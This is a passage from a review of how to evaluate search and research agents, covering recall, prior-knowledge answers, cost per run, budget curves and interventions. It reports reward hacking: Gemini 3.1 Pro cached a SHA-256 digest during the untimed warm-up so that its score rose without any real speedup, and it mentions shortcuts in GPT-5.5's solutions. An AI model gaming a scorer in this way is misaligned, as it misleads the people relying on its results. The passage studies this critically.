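Difficult questions alone could produce this pattern, since they take longer and lead to more mistakes. To hold difficulty constant, Liu and Zhu compared different agents on the same question. On questions that some agents answered correctly and others did not, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches on average, and their recall of gold documents was 54 percentage points higher.

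The most likely explanation is that agents stop when they find what they need and continue when they don't. In 48% to 64% of failed runs, depending on the agent, the agent never found a gold document. Stopping those runs sooner would save money but would not make the answers correct, because the agents needed to try a different line of search.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* describes how a run can get stuck on an unsupported guess. When searches found no support for a guess, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the original clues, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 tended to keep searching for the same candidate. This difference may help explain why GPT-5.5 did much better on BrowseComp-Plus.

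On the 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Stronger agents are more likely to find a gold document and may also read better, so giving the document to the agents that missed it wouldn't necessarily raise their accuracy to 73.8%. When Liu and Zhu adjusted for recall, the advantage of each stronger agent over gpt-oss-120b shrank by 56% to 60%. The rest of the advantage must come from something else, such as better use of the documents.

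Repeated queries are a weaker clue. In gpt-oss-120b's runs, 5.0% of queries were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 1.5% or less for the other agents. Repetition was associated with a lower chance of finding a gold document on the same question, but the association was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between agents. It may arise mostly because the weakest agent repeats itself most.

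### Answers that come before the evidence

An agent may find a gold document because it guessed the answer and searched for it by name. High recall then partly reflects what the model already knew. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their analysis can't separate skilled queries from queries based on prior knowledge.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that such knowledge matters a lot. Without search tools, GLM 5.1 answered 23.3% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5%. Their scores fell to 9.4% and 2.3% when they were given a search tool for the BrowseComp-Plus collection with every evidence and gold document removed.

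The same study traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. This is consistent with the 2.2% success rate of agents that missed the gold document, because a model that gets the right answer mostly from memory can usually still find the page that confirms it.

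Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly in *FORT-Searcher*. They record the first round in which the correct answer appears, either in a retrieved document or in the model's own text, and call it the answer hit time. They also measure the share of successful runs in which the model names the answer before any retrieved document contains it. Three people checked 200 runs by hand. They confirmed an early guess in 89% of the runs that the automatic check had flagged and found early guesses in 3% of the others.

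The measures were designed to compare sets of practice questions for training search agents. One agent, running on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was about equally accurate on two such sets.

| Measure | REDSearcher questions | FORT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Searches and page requests | 92 | 141 |
| Round in which the answer first appeared | 19 | 47 |
| Answer named before evidence | 12% | 11% |

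Agents took far longer to find the answers to the FORT questions, a difference the accuracy figures don't show. The number of searches can also be misleading, because an agent may spend most of them checking an answer it saw almost immediately. With a stronger model, runs on a third set, OpenSeeker, averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer had typically appeared by round 2.5.

All these figures except accuracy cover successful runs only. An answer's first appearance also doesn't show that the agent recognised it. For example, a list of all the state birds contains "mountain bluebird", but it doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet worked out which state the question means.

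### What a limit of 20 searches would cost

Agents find most of their evidence early, but Liu and Zhu estimate that limiting them to 20 episodes would still reduce each agent's accuracy to between 86% and 92% of its original level. An agent that answers 70% of questions correctly would then answer between 60% and 65% correctly.

The estimate for a 20-search limit comes from completed runs, none of which were stopped early. It counts the correct runs that found their first gold document by episode 20. It also counts correct runs that never found one, on the grounds that the limit could not have made them miss a gold document. The estimate assumes that an agent forced to answer after 20 searches would have given the same answer it gave later.

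This assumption is doubtful for both groups. An agent that found the decisive page at search 18 may have spent the next ten searches realizing it was decisive, and one that never found a gold document may have pieced the answer together from other pages late in the run. The true loss could therefore be larger, and Liu and Zhu describe their figure as an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain.

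More searching can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which their method can't detect because it starts from runs that ended correctly. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested early answers directly by making an agent called Search-R1 answer after a fixed number of searches. On 200 questions, its accuracy was 43.0% after two searches and 46.0% after three, compared with 46.5% when it decided when to stop. On ten questions, it had the correct answer at some point but kept searching and ended up wrong. Search-R1 averaged fewer than three searches per question, so these results are weak evidence about runs of 20 or 30 searches. Repeating the experiment on BrowseComp-Plus would show whether they hold for longer runs.

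### The same pattern on the open web

BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection, and agents might behave differently with a real search engine. Liu and Zhu repeated the study with a commercial web search service on 200 questions from BrowseComp, the source of BrowseComp-Plus's questions. Only four agents completed these runs within the budget.

GLM 5.1 was again the most accurate, at 64.0%, with about 65 search and page-opening calls per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 calls and scored 61.5%. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions for which the agent had gathered enough evidence, but at only 0.12 with the number of calls.

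This replication is weaker than the main study. Nobody has labelled the whole web, so a language model judged whether each search produced an important new fact and whether the facts together were sufficient. If the model was more likely to call the evidence sufficient when a run was moving towards a plausible answer, the correlation would be too high. With only four agents, even an unbiased correlation of 0.99 is a rough indication.

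### Does the evidence reach the answer?

Relevance labels show what an agent found but not how the agent used it. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each run into a graph in which every query is a node. An arrow connects one query to a later one if something the first retrieved helped to form the second. Arrows also connect queries to the final answer if they support it. A special node marks content that came from neither the question nor a retrieved document.

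A program extracts the queries, and a language model classifies which earlier results contributed to each one. The resulting links between results and queries agreed fairly well with those in graphs that people drew for 100 runs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The diagnosis depends on the type of question. In some questions, each clue is needed to understand the next, so the supporting evidence should form one long path. Others list independent clues about a single target, so the evidence should lead directly to the answer. Sang and colleagues score how well the graph fits the expected shape, how many of the question's requirements the supporting queries address, and how much unsupported prior knowledge enters the answer.

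In a test of five agents on 270 questions, a randomly chosen correct run had a higher combined score than a randomly chosen incorrect run from the same agent about 84% to 86% of the time. Where a requirement appears matters, because an agent can mention it in a query and still ignore it when answering. On the BrowseComp questions, a measure that counted requirements only along the main path to the answer scored the correct run higher 76% of the time. A measure that counted requirements appearing in any query did so 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

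These comparisons use runs of one agent on different questions. Easy questions probably produce both tidy graphs and correct answers, so question difficulty may explain part of the association. Comparing agents on the same question, as Liu and Zhu did, would remove this effect.

Sang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to read the full record of each run and predict whether the answer was correct. Its predictions were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the graph score and about 58% for labelling every run incorrect. Some of the graph score's lead may come from its cutoff, which the researchers set using known results on other questions. GPT-5.2 labelled too many runs incorrect and recognised fewer than half of the correct ones, which a better cutoff might have fixed.

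Cases where the score and the outcome disagree are more informative than the averages. Sang and colleagues examined 100 of them, 68 wrong answers with high scores and 32 correct answers with low scores. In one high-scoring failure, the graph score did not reflect that the agent had connected the clues to the musician Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without evidence, then built a neat chain of support around them while ignoring facts that contradicted the question. In one low-scoring success, the agent found the right answer through a series of nearly identical queries, a problem that accuracy alone would have hidden.

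### One number for a whole trajectory

A developer who wants to rank agents may prefer a single number that covers both the answer and the search. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, define the utility of a run as

$$U=\text{correct}\times\sqrt{\text{efficiency}\times\text{quality}}$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Efficiency falls as the agent takes more actions, with an extra penalty for consecutive actions that bring nothing new. Quality combines how well the cited evidence supports the answer with how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information.

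The software decides whether an action brought anything new by comparing the embedding of the retrieved text with the embedding of the correct answer. The action counts as a gain only if the text is closer to the answer than anything retrieved before. This method needs no labelled documents, but it undervalues intermediate steps. For example, a page that identifies Idaho as the state may be no closer to "mountain bluebird" than a general page about birds, even though it solves most of the problem.

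On 500 tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest accuracy of the open agents, 65.8%, but a utility of only 0.65. AgentFounder had an accuracy of 60.1% and a utility of 0.81. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy did not reflect how inefficiently it searched.

However, the published utilities don't fit the formula. Wrong answers score 0, so an agent that is right 60.1% of the time should average no more than about 0.60 unless many runs score above 1. Multiplying each agent's accuracy by the square root of its average efficiency times its average quality gives about 0.54 for AgentFounder, 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.54 for a third agent, WebSailor-V2. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the lowest reported efficiency of the three, but the large gap in utility is not reliable.

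TRACE also measures how close an agent is to solving a task it fails. The agent receives the opening part of an ideal solution, and the minimum hint rate is the smallest fraction of the solution that lets it succeed at least 90% of the time. AgentFounder and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved two of 50 very hard tasks without help, a pass rate of 4%, but AgentFounder needed 22% of the solution on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 35%. The measure works only on tasks with a prepared solution path, and an agent that would have taken a different route may get less from the hint.

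### Questions that models can answer from memory

Recall predicts accuracy well for obscure questions, but it can be almost irrelevant for ordinary ones. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on 84 queries from Bing's search logs. The queries call for a long report instead of a short answer. *RAVine* used a language model to score each report's completeness against a list of facts, and human relevance labels to score the searches separately.

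The nine combinations of model and thinking mode found only 5% to 9% of the relevant pages when the context limit was 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recall, 8.8%, and a completeness score of 24.0. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had the lowest recall, 5.0%, and the highest completeness score, 43.5. Across all nine, the correlation between recall and completeness is about −0.1, whereas Liu and Zhu found 0.99.

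The models' prior knowledge probably explains much of the contrast. RAVine examined runs that found no relevant page and still produced reports with correct facts. For some models, such runs supplied more than half of the total completeness score. A reader who saw only these reports would not know that the pages the agent found did not support them. An ordinary topic may also have many interchangeable pages, so an agent can write a good report without finding most of them.

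RAVine's own measure of efficiency, search gain, is the average increase in recall per search. Within a single run, these increases add up to the final recall, so search gain equals final recall divided by the number of searches. An agent that finds 10% of the relevant pages with one search and then stops has a gain of 10%. An agent that finds 30% with six searches has a gain of 5%, although it found three times as many pages.

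The labels reveal when an agent keeps searching but finds little more. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B without thinking took 9.3 turns per query and found 5.9% of the relevant pages. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it took 113.3 turns and found 6.3%, while its completeness score fell from 12.4 to 10.1.

### Fourteen million searches without labels

Benchmarks cover a few hundred questions that researchers chose. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do outside benchmarks, using 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for agents. The requests came from 558 internet addresses in 25 countries between June and December 2025. The service doesn't record which requests belong together, so a trained classifier grouped them into 3.97 million sessions by topic and timing.

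Nearly half of the sessions had only one query. Of the others, 90% had ten queries or fewer, far fewer than typical runs on BrowseComp-Plus. Agents almost never changed the number of results they asked for during a session, which suggests that developers fix it in the code.

A language model sorted each pair of consecutive queries by how the second differed from the first.

| Change | Share of all changes | Overlap in documents returned | New words found in earlier results |
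|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another aspect of the topic | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| Repeating nearly the same query | 32% | 78% | 21% |
| Narrowing the query | 22% | 23% | 78% |
| Broadening the query | 9% | 23% | 53% |

Agents rarely broaden a query. In fact-seeking sessions, the share of near-repeat queries rose to 43% by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues suggest treating repetition as a sign that a search has stalled. The rise may partly occur because agents that find their answer early leave the sample, and those that remain are more likely to be struggling.

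The last column of the table shows the context-driven term adoption rate, which is the share of a query's new words that also occur in documents the agent has already retrieved. It averages 54%. If an agent searches for "state capitol height", reads a page that mentions Boise and then searches for "Boise capitol height", the one new word, "Boise", counts as adopted.

The match doesn't prove that the word came from the page. Several retrieved documents together contain thousands of words, some of which will match the next query by chance, and the model might have generated "Boise" without the page. Checking the same queries against documents from unrelated sessions would show how often matches occur by chance. The low rate for repeated queries is partly due to the formula, which gives 0 to any query with no new words.

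These agents may also not be typical. Many of the clients could be research projects, and a few clients may account for much of the traffic. Fewer than 0.4% of a million sampled queries closely resembled a question from any of four well-known benchmarks, but this may undercount benchmark use. Agents working on a benchmark question often search for one clue at a time, and those queries would not resemble the full question.

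The logs contain no final answers, no record of which pages the agents found useful and no relevance labels. A session that ends after four queries may have succeeded, run out of budget or crashed. A near-repeat may be a wasted search, or it may correct a spelling mistake and find the page that the agent needed. Ning and colleagues can therefore describe how often agents repeat, narrow or change their queries, but they can't tell which of these patterns led to better answers.

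## What a run costs and how to compare agents at equal cost

Wasted searches and failed experiments matter to users mainly because somebody has to pay for them. Researchers report an agent's resource use in steps, tokens, money or elapsed time, and an agent can be efficient by one of these measures and inefficient by another.

### Steps, tokens, money and time

Agents with the same step limit can do different amounts of work. In FML-bench, where calls to the language model don't count as steps, The AI Scientist v1 used about 23,000 tokens per step and OpenEvolve about 9,000 under the same 100-step limit. The length of experiments also varies, since Zou and colleagues allowed tasks on which a single validation run takes up to 40 minutes.

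Token counts include the agent's deliberation, but token prices differ between models. Li and colleagues recorded 29.4 million tokens per task for GLM-5.2 and 3.2 million for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 used nine times as many tokens but cost only twice as much, because its tokens averaged about $1.12 per million and GPT-5.5's about $5.16.

Providers also usually charge more for a model's output than for its input, and output includes the reasoning the model writes before its answer, even if the user never sees it. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of benchmark runs that used it. Agents that reread a long history at every turn probably spend a larger share on input.

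Providers often discount that repeated input because they can cache it, meaning they store their processing of a text and reuse it. If an agent takes 100 turns and its history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, it sends about 10 million input tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, caching would cut the input bill by 88%.

Measuring cost in money lets us compare agents that use different models, but we have to choose which prices to use. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of what providers charge for text and code models, found different prices for one model at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices charged by resellers. List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

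The model may not be the main expense of a run. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents had constant access to four servers with Nvidia's H100 chips and ran many experiments. These experiments accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so comparing only token costs would have missed most of the spending.

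Elapsed time is the hardest of the four to interpret. FML-bench measures it from the agent's first action to the final test, so a run may be slow because the agent reasoned for a long time, the model provider was busy, or an edit made the program slower to train. A faster chip shortens the run even if the agent is unchanged. Running four attempts in parallel takes about a quarter as long as running them one after another, but costs the same.

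### Cost and results in FML-bench

Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an agent spent and its final result. They concluded that under a fixed step budget, how an agent allocates its computing matters more than how much it uses. All the runs behind the correlation had the same step limit and the same model, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget or a more expensive model would improve results.

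Spending also varied too little between the agents to show much about the value of spending more. Their average token use ranged from 0.93 to 2.29 million, and their average running time only from 27 to 32 hours. An average run would have cost between $62 and $72, depending on the agent, assuming $2 an hour for the chip and $5 per million tokens.

The same runs suggest that longer searches did help. Five of the six agents found their best program after step 70 on average. With a limit of 50 steps, The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA would have lost about 30% of their validation gain, though some of that 30% was probably luck. The effect of another 100 steps is unknown, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed budget may have affected the ranking.

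### At a fixed budget, at a fixed score, or along the whole curve

Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note for METR, treats an agent's score as a function of its spending. An evaluator can then fix the budget and compare scores, fix a score and compare the budgets needed to reach it, or publish the whole curve.

The choice matters when the curves cross, as they do for these two invented agents:

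| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| $20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| $50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $200 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Agent A is better at $20 and agent B at $200. The better agent also depends on the target score, since agent A reaches 0.40 for a quarter of agent B's price but doesn't reach 0.80 at any budget in the table. Averaging each curve into one number hides these differences, because the average depends on where the evaluator cuts the curves off. With the full curves, readers can compare the agents at their own budget. Cunningham points out that a single score would be enough if both curves went flat after a few dollars.

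For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the note describes a simpler measure called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $10 per success, while one that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $8 per success. These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success.

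METR's speedrun experiment compares agents with people in this way. Estimates from two prolific contributors to the contest imply that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR values at roughly $2,500. By that estimate, an agent that gained 1% for $1,000 and then stalled would be ahead of a human with the same budget until spending reached $2,500, and behind after that. METR calls this crossing point the expenditure horizon. It spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. The human figure is very uncertain, and a different one would change the horizon.

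METR first had to correct the agents' curves for lucky measurements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had rising curves, but their final programs were no faster than the starting program when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had real gains, but these were smaller than their raw curves showed.

An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so a single long run may not show how the agent would score on smaller budgets. The AI Scientist v2, for example, has a timetable for 100 steps that leaves the boldest ideas until after step 30. Its score at step 30 is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with a 30-step budget and a timetable to match. Cunningham recommends telling agents their budget in advance. Separate runs at each budget would then give a fairer curve of score against budget, but they would cost more.

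### Five models and their bills

Li and colleagues' results allow a comparison at real prices. They ran the models in June and July 2026 and calculated the cost of model usage from public prices. Their dollar figures are averages per run, so a best-of-three score costs three times as much:

| Model | Cost of one run | Average score | Cost of three runs | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.9 | 0.739 | $269.7 | 0.790 |
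| GLM-5.2 | $33.0 | 0.682 | $99.0 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.5 | 0.663 | $49.5 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $4.3 | 0.502 | $12.9 | 0.668 |
| LongCat-2.0 | $3.9 | 0.572 | $11.7 | 0.674 |

On the best of three runs, GPT-5.5 costs less and scores higher than GLM-5.2, and LongCat-2.0 costs less and scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On average score, GLM-5.2 scores higher than GPT-5.5 but costs twice as much, so only DeepSeek V4 Pro still loses on both cost and score. The other two models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code, had lower best-of-three and average scores than GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, so they could not beat either model on both cost and score, however little they cost.

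GLM-5.2's lead over GPT-5.5 on average score is small, about the same size as the standard error of 0.02 estimated earlier for such differences. LongCat-2.0's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is much more certain on average score, where it is 0.070, than on the best of three, where it is 0.006.

Comparing several runs of a cheaper agent with one run of a more expensive agent is more useful than comparing agents at the same number of runs. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost $49.5 and their best result averaged 0.772, whereas a single run of Claude Opus 4.7 cost $89.9 and averaged 0.739. Three runs of LongCat-2.0 also cost less than one run of GPT-5.5, and their best result scored slightly higher. For a single run, Claude Opus 4.7 is still the best choice for quality. For a user who can pick the best of three, moving from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 adds 0.018 for about $220 a task. However, the shortcuts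 among GPT-5.5's best solutions, described earlier, may make GPT-5.5 look like better value than it is.

Li and colleagues priced all input without cache discounts, to treat the models consistently. This probably overstates some bills more than others. For example, if caching cut GLM-5.2's bill by 80% and GPT-5.5's by half, GLM-5.2 would cost $6.6 a run and GPT-5.5 about $8.3, so GPT-5.5 would no longer be the cheaper of the two.

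The bills also leave out the cost of the machines on which the agents ran their experiments. GPT-5.5 took 70 minutes per task on average. At a hypothetical $10 an hour, the machine would add about $12 and bring the total to about $28. LongCat-2.0 took longer, and if its runs lasted just under two and a half hours, the two models would cost the same. Many of the tasks need only a modest computer, but for tasks that involve training a model, the large cost advantage of the cheap models could shrink or disappear.

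### Why a cost figure needs a date

In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. They found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

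At 13-fold a year, costs fall about fivefold in eight months, which is as large as the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the table above. An agent whose cost was measured in September may therefore look five times as efficient as one measured in January only because it ran on a newer model. Costs also fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later.

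These rates may not carry over to search agents. According to the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, which are very different from a research run of 100 experiments. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task at constant quality, but the data were too limited to rule one out, covering only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's dataset.

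Zhu found that prices per token, adjusted for quality, fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Much of the disagreement with Epoch arises because Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu tracks list prices across the market. Token prices also don't reflect any savings from models that need fewer tokens to do the same work.

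Both approaches find that the savings come from newer models. The price of an existing model hardly changes, and it can rise. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash both became more expensive when their promotional launch prices ended. Repeating Li and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.5 a few months later could therefore cost about as much as before, even if a newer model could reach the same score for much less. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that achieving the best performance keeps getting more expensive, even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls.

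Readers can recalculate the cost of a run at current prices if the researchers publish separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, the hours used on each type of machine, and the date of the original prices. They can't do this from a total alone, such as $16.5 per task, because they don't know the mix of tokens behind it.

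## Acting on a process measure: interventions and training

Failed information searches are usually longer than successful ones, but this correlation can't show whether long searches cause failure or are only a symptom of it. An intervention is a stronger test, because if a process measure identifies a real fault, changing the agent's behaviour in response should improve its results. Estimates from finished runs, such as Liu and Zhu's estimate of the downside of a 20-search limit, can't replace this test.

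The result of an intervention can also mislead us about the diagnosis. A remedy can fail even though the diagnosis was right, or it can succeed for an unrelated reason, especially if it changes several things at once.

### How AdaptiveSearch works

Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch to test their explanation of why greedy search does well on some tasks and badly on others. It has 100 steps, like the other agents, and works in two phases.

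The first phase is identical to Autoresearch's greedy search. From step 51 onwards, the software also calculates the average slope of the best-so-far curve over the last 50 steps:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{P_k-P_{k-50}}{50}$$

Here $P_k$ is the best validation gain up to step $k$. The first phase ends when the slope is 0.0005 or less, so a gain of up to 0.025 over 50 steps still counts as a stall.

In the second phase, AdaptiveSearch returns to the best programs it has found and develops up to three of them as separate branches, taking one step in each in turn. It opens three branches if more than 30 steps remain, two if 16 to 30 remain, and one if 4 to 15 remain. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from those in the other branches, not just different settings. Each branch then proceeds greedily, and the agent never goes back to the first phase.

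Reach and effective dimension, calculated separately for each branch, affect the instructions for the next idea:

| Recent improvements in the branch | Position in embedding space | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 in 20 steps | Reach below 30% of the greatest reach in earlier runs on the task | Try deeper changes to the algorithm |
| Fewer than 2 in 5 steps | Effective dimension above 1.25 | Refine the direction that last succeeded |

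If both conditions hold, the model has to make deeper changes within its most promising direction.

Some of these rules are less adaptive than they look. On three of the 18 tasks, Autoresearch's average gain was below 0.01. On such tasks, AdaptiveSearch would nearly always switch at step 51, even if it was still improving, so the slope test in effect sets a fixed switching time. The 20-step window is also longer than any branch, because the three branches share at most 49 steps after the switch and get no more than 17 each. All six original agents had an average effective dimension above 1.25, so a stalled branch may meet that condition most of the time.

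### A small lead with several possible causes

AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 over the 18 tasks, compared with 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2 and 0.192 for Autoresearch. It won 58.6% of its pairwise comparisons, and the other two each won 56.2%. Zou and colleagues describe this result both as validation of their hypothesis and as preliminary support for it. "Preliminary support" is more accurate, because the lead of 0.015 is about as large as its standard error. Confirming the lead would take roughly 21 runs of every task for each agent instead of three.

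The pattern across tasks is more encouraging. As the hypothesis predicts, AdaptiveSearch nearly matched Autoresearch on the nine dense tasks (0.345 against 0.349) and scored about twice as high on the nine sparse ones (0.071 against 0.035). If AdaptiveSearch's results vary about as much as those of The AI Scientist v2, the difference on the sparse tasks is around two and a half times its standard error. However, the circular sorting of tasks described earlier may exaggerate this difference.

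The two agents follow the same rule for at least 51 steps, so any real advantage must arise after that. Luck in the first half could still account for part of the difference. The software could remove this effect by saving each run at the switch and continuing it both with and without branches.

Even a secure lead would not show that the process measures were useful, because the second phase adds steering by reach and effective dimension together with several branches, a return to earlier programs, and a demand for different mechanisms. Zou and colleagues report no ablation (a comparison with versions that lack one of these parts), so the branches alone might provide the whole benefit.

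AdaptiveSearch also had information that an agent would lack on a new problem. The switch uses only the current run, but the 30% threshold for reach depends on the greatest reach among the 324 earlier runs on the same tasks. That number doesn't show which ideas worked, so the advantage is probably small. But Zou and colleagues formed their hypothesis from results on these 18 tasks, so a trial on new tasks would be more convincing.

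### Erasing what an agent has learned

To find out whether agents use what they learn from their own trials, Li and colleagues continued each run in two ways from a point near its middle. In one continuation, the agent kept its full history. In the other, they restarted it with the same program but without its context, its notes or the comments in its code. They then compared the scores of the next commit in each continuation.

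Across 32 tasks, keeping the history raised the average score by 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, the smallest and largest positive effects among the seven models. The effect for Kimi K2.7 Code was slightly negative (−0.013) because, in a few runs with the history intact, the model committed unfinished work that scored zero. It still did better with its history on 17 tasks and worse on 10.

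If a single commit varies about as much as a whole run, these averages have standard errors of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. LongCat-2.0's benefit is then well beyond chance, but Claude Opus 4.7's is not. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models depend more on accumulated experience, but lower scores may also leave more room for improvement.

The paired runs show how the history helps. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had found that one common method scored poorly and had abandoned it. After the restart, it returned to that method in its first commit. On another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same plan in both continuations, but after the restart it couldn't recover the detailed settings that had made its code fast.

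An agent's history can also hurt its performance. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried the stronger of two algorithms and abandoned it after one slow measurement. With its history erased, it tried that algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original run. In a log of the original run, the agent would appear to be sensibly avoiding a known failure, so a low rate of repeated attempts isn't always a good sign.

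The experiment covers only the next commit, because an agent that continues can rebuild what it has lost. The effect on the final score could be much smaller.

### Carrying lessons to other tasks

Li and colleagues also tested whether experience helps on a different task. Each model reviewed its best run on one task from each of the four categories and wrote a short file of lessons on what worked, what failed and what it would recommend. It then attempted 19 other tasks three times each, with the lessons from the matching category. For the six models with published averages, the table shows the change from their earlier runs without lessons.

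| Model | Change in average | Change in best of three |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

With 57 runs on each side, the standard error of a change in the average is about 0.02 to 0.035, so only the largest one or two gains can be distinguished from noise.

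DeepSeek V4 Pro provides the best evidence linking a diagnosis to a remedy. It had kept only 80% of its peak score at the end of a run, less than any other model. The lessons it wrote stressed checking the rules, verifying results and undoing bad changes. With the lessons, the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Raising those 13 scores to about 0.41 would be enough to produce the whole gain of 0.093. Because the model wrote the lessons without seeing its stage scores, this result supports the diagnosis but doesn't show that the scores were needed to find the remedy.

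The form of the experience also matters. For the three models Li and colleagues tested, written lessons raised the average by 0.035, while access to all the files from the earlier run lowered it by 0.007. Lessons didn't transfer well between models. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat-2.0's.

Some lessons were misapplied. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to store results for reuse and spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was new, so storing results only slowed the program.

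Gemini 3.1 Pro's case is more serious. It had written down "semantic mocking" as a technique worth reusing. One of its new tasks was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint called a digest. Gemini's program calculated the digest during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score on the task rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster. Averaged over 19 tasks, that gain is 0.033. Without it, Gemini's change in best-of-three score would be about −0.030 instead of +0.003. In a test based only on scores, the shortcut would have passed for successful learning.

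### Rewriting the harness

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 study how LongCat-2.0 behaved on three software-speed tasks and rewrite the harness in response. Over four rounds, Claude could change only the standing instructions and some small scripts that run automatically at set points. The final harness tells the agent to work out what the scoring program rewards, try a larger change when the score levels off, and restore its best version before finishing.

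Every five commits, a script prompts the agent to consider whether it has stalled. On one task, LongCat-2.0 responded by rewriting its Python program in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The idea is the same as in AdaptiveSearch, except that here the model decides whether progress has stopped.

| Where Li and colleagues tested the new harness | Change in average |
|---|---|
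| The three original tasks, LongCat-2.0 | +0.12 |
| Other software-speed tasks, LongCat-2.0 | +0.06 |
| Software-speed tasks, GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated kinds of task | No clear gain |

The largest gain is on the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 used to design the harness, so it probably overstates the benefit. The gain of 0.06 on other tasks is a fairer estimate, though it is at most about 2.5 times its standard error. The instruction to find out what the scoring program rewards could also encourage shortcuts like Gemini's, so someone should read the winning programs before crediting the harness with better research.

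### Rewarding well-judged searches

A developer can also build a process measure into training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and a useful search gets no reward if a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

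Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, add a reward for each decision to search or not to search. They first estimate how reliable the model's next conclusion would be. For this, they sample several versions of the conclusion and measure how probable the model finds its own words. A curve fitted before training, from 50,000 points in earlier searches, converts that figure into an expected accuracy $R$. The scores are

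$$\text{no search}: R-b,\qquad \text{search}: R_{\text{with results}}-R_{\text{without results}}$$

where $b$ is the expected accuracy at the model's average level of uncertainty before training.

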